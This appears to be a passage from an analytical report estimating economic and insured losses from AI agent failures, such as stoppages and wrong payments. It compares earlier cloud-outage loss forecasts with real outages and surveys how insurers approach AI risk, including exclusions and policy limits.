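| Stoppage | Organisations affected | 10,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | $72 million–1.1 billion |
| Stoppage | Loss per organisation-hour | $100 | $600 | $4,000 | $60 million–2.4 billion |
| Stoppage | Hours stopped | 3 | 12 | 72 | $90 million–2.2 billion |
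| Wrong payments | Organisations affected | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | $20 million–2 billion |
| Wrong payments | Payments per organisation-hour | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | $50 million–1 billion |
| Wrong payments | Hours until stopped | 1 | 8 | 168 | $25 million–4.2 billion |
| Wrong payments | Average payment | $50 | $500 | $5,000 | $92 million–1.3 billion |
| Wrong payments | Share never recovered | 5% | 30% | 90% | $100 million–440 million |

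Time to detection matters most for wrong payments, because it could be anything from minutes to weeks. Anthropic took weeks to trace a slight decline in the quality of Claude's answers, but companies would probably notice missing money sooner. A week is therefore a reasonable upper limit on detection time for wrong payments, though not for every kind of mistake.

Permissions limit how much harm an agent can do in that time. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) argues that insurers should ask what authority a company has given its agents, which systems they can change and which actions need approval. The same model is much riskier in a payment system than in a drafting tool. In the example, each company's agents pay out $100,000 an hour. If they needed a person's approval to exceed $20,000 an hour, the total loss would fall from $200 million to $40 million, whatever caused the fault.

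Speed and reversibility also affect each other. A slow agent gives people time to cancel its first mistakes before it makes many more. A bank can make some mistakes reversible by holding a payment for an hour before releasing it. A backup can make a deletion reversible without delaying it, unless the agent can delete the backup too.

### Adjusting losses from ordinary software

Estimates based on losses from ordinary software are probably too low for agents' wrong actions. Trout and colleagues note that agents often appear healthy while producing plausible but wrong results. Security alarms may not help, since an agent can do damage using access that its owner deliberately gave it. A conventional program usually repeats one mistake in much the same form, which makes it easier to find and reverse, whereas an agent that misunderstands a task could make many different mistakes, each needing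 its own repair.

For stoppages, the adjustment should usually be downward. Many of the tasks that agents do today, such as writing code or summarising documents, can wait a few hours or go back to staff. If every organisation in the stoppage example gave the work to staff after two hours, and this cut its hourly losses by 40% from then on, the 12-hour stoppage would cost as much as 2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8 full hours, and the total would fall from $360 million to $240 million. Trout and colleagues also report that most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup with a second provider, which would reduce the number of organisations affected.

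This second adjustment will shrink over time. A company that has replaced its support staff with agents has nobody to take the work back, and where staff remain, they may forget how to do it. A forecast for 2030 should therefore assume a higher loss per organisation-hour than one for 2027, even if agents do the same tasks.

### How an earlier forecast compares with real outages

Insurers have tried to estimate the cost of large software failures before they happen. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's *Cloud Down* (2018) modelled the failure of leading cloud providers, using data on 12.4 million American businesses. For each business it calculated

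loss per day = daily revenue × share of business done online × gross profit ratio.

Lloyd's and AIR expected a failure of the largest cloud provider to cost American businesses $14.7 billion if it lasted three to six days, and $5.9 billion if it lasted half a day to a day. They did not name the provider, but it was presumably AWS. No large cloud provider has since failed completely for several days, so only the shorter scenario can be compared with a real outage.

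| | Scenario for the largest provider | AWS outage, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Every service in every region | Mainly one region, with some effects elsewhere |
| Duration | 12 to 24 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Loss to US companies | $5.9 billion ($3.7–10.5 billion) | $500–650 million |
| Insured loss | $1.1 billion ($0.6–2 billion) | $38–581 million |

The scenario's estimated loss was about ten times the later estimate for the real AWS outage. An outage at even the tenth-largest provider was predicted to cause a loss of $850 million, more than the AWS outage caused. Companies had also become more dependent on the cloud since 2018, which should have made the real loss larger.

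Much of the gap comes from the extent of the failure. Lloyd's and AIR assumed that the provider would go down everywhere, whereas the AWS outage was mostly in Northern Virginia. It was also partial for most of its duration. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) describes a severe phase of about 2 hours and 36 minutes, followed by 7.5 hours of more scattered problems.

The assumed recovery time also matters. Lloyd's and AIR assumed that companies would take another one to seven days to return to normal after the cloud came back, or 2.7 days on average. Losses would fall steadily over that time, making them equivalent to 1.3 days of full losses. In the shorter scenario, where the outage averages three-quarters of a day, roughly two-thirds of the disruption happens after the provider has fixed the problem. Some companies do recover that slowly, as Delta did after the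 CrowdStrike failure, but the assumption is a poor fit for a website that works again as soon as its database does.

The model's focus on online business may also have put the losses in the wrong industries. Because manufacturers take many orders electronically, the model assigned them $8.6 billion of the $14.7 billion loss in the longer scenario, and only $32 million to a group of industries that included healthcare. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost manufacturers $36 million and healthcare companies $1.94 billion. The failures were different, and hospitals rely more on their own computers than on the cloud, but the share of orders that arrive online is a weak measure of how much a company loses when its software fails. The number of tokens a company buys would be a similarly weak measure of its dependence on agents.

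Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was closer to the scenario in some ways. It lasted almost 24 hours, and Hinton reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding at its worst. Anderson Economic Group's figures imply a US loss of about $4.2 billion, assuming the United States bore the whole cost of the flight halt. That is within the scenario's range, probably by coincidence, because the outage mainly affected email and the estimate includes wasted time. Lloyd's and AIR expected insurers to pay 18% of the loss, which would be about $770 million. CyberCube expected insurers to pay less than $100 million worldwide.

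Other forecasts predict even larger losses and remain untested. Shen (2017) reported that Lloyd's and the analytics company Cyence expected a major attack on cloud services to cost $53 billion on average, with a range of $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) put the loss at $22.2 billion if a cloud provider lost large amounts of data, and at $23.8 billion if a flaw in a leading operating system caused widespread data loss. The CrowdStrike failure disabled millions of computers with the same operating system but left most of their data intact, and insurers expected to pay far less. If agents deleted data at many companies, the failure would resemble the 2019 scenarios more closely than any outage has.

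A forecaster could reasonably estimate the cost of a more typical cloud failure by taking the loss from a published scenario for a complete failure and dividing it by five to ten. That correction relies mostly on a single outage, and there is no basis for applying it to failures in which agents take wrong actions.

### What insurers expect from agent failures

Insurers and brokers have discussed agent failures at length but published few loss estimates. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a fault at a model provider that caused a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports the interview.

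Kalinich did not say how large each of the thousand losses would be. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) cites an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. A thousand claims of $15 million each would total slightly more than that. Aon benefits when companies worry about such losses because it earns money by arranging insurance, but this arithmetic supports Kalinich's concern.

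Trout and colleagues describe a much larger disaster, with about $100 billion in direct damage. They argue that the United States could lose several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors panicked. They model this on the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a shortage of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Their scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they give no probability for it and do not calculate the $100 billion from the number of companies affected or the length of the failure.

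Under the loss formula, a stoppage would cost $100 billion if a million organisations each lost $1,400 an hour for three days. That is 14 times as many organisations as in the AWS outage, each losing 2.5 times as much per hour, for five times as long. Wrong actions that destroyed data or equipment could cause the same total loss while affecting fewer organisations.

The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit directly from a larger market for AI insurance. Kalinich and several employees of the insurer QBE are also authors, so their public warnings are not independent support for the scenario. They may not agree with all of it, because the authors state that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

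Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, told Reuters that the company treats AI as a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new cyber risk, according to Claims Journal. If an agent causes a conventional cyber incident, QBE's cyber policies still cover the resulting loss. QBE has a commercial interest in this view because it already sells those policies, and the view leaves out the harder cases. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, which sells insurance for such cases, told Reuters that coverage is less clear when an agent causes a loss without an attacker or any unauthorised access.

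Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, argues that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. A hurricane damages one region, so an insurer can limit its losses by selling policies elsewhere, but this does not work if customers on every continent use the same model. The argument is sound, although Gallagher Re would gain business if insurers bought more protection against such losses. Bolivar's account does not estimate how large the losses would be.

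### Exclusions and low limits

Insurers' contracts may show what they expect better than their public statements do, because a badly written contract costs them money. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and exclude large outages at model providers. Chubb covers some AI incidents but not ones that could hit many customers at once. W. R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to use an exclusion but had no immediate plans to apply it.

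*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurers, because a failure at one model provider could cause losses at many insurers at once. The comparison relies mainly on public descriptions of the products, so it does not show which claims insurers would pay.

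Ordinary cyber insurance has fewer restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* reports that competition has discouraged insurers from excluding widespread failures. Reuters found in August 2026 that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Some, however, were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many customers.

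Even without an exclusion, insurers might pay very little for the stoppage in the example above. A policy with a 12-hour waiting period would pay nothing, because the stoppage would end just as cover began. Policies with an eight-hour waiting period would cover only the last four hours. They would pay at most $120 million of the $360 million, and only if every affected organisation had such a policy and could prove its loss.
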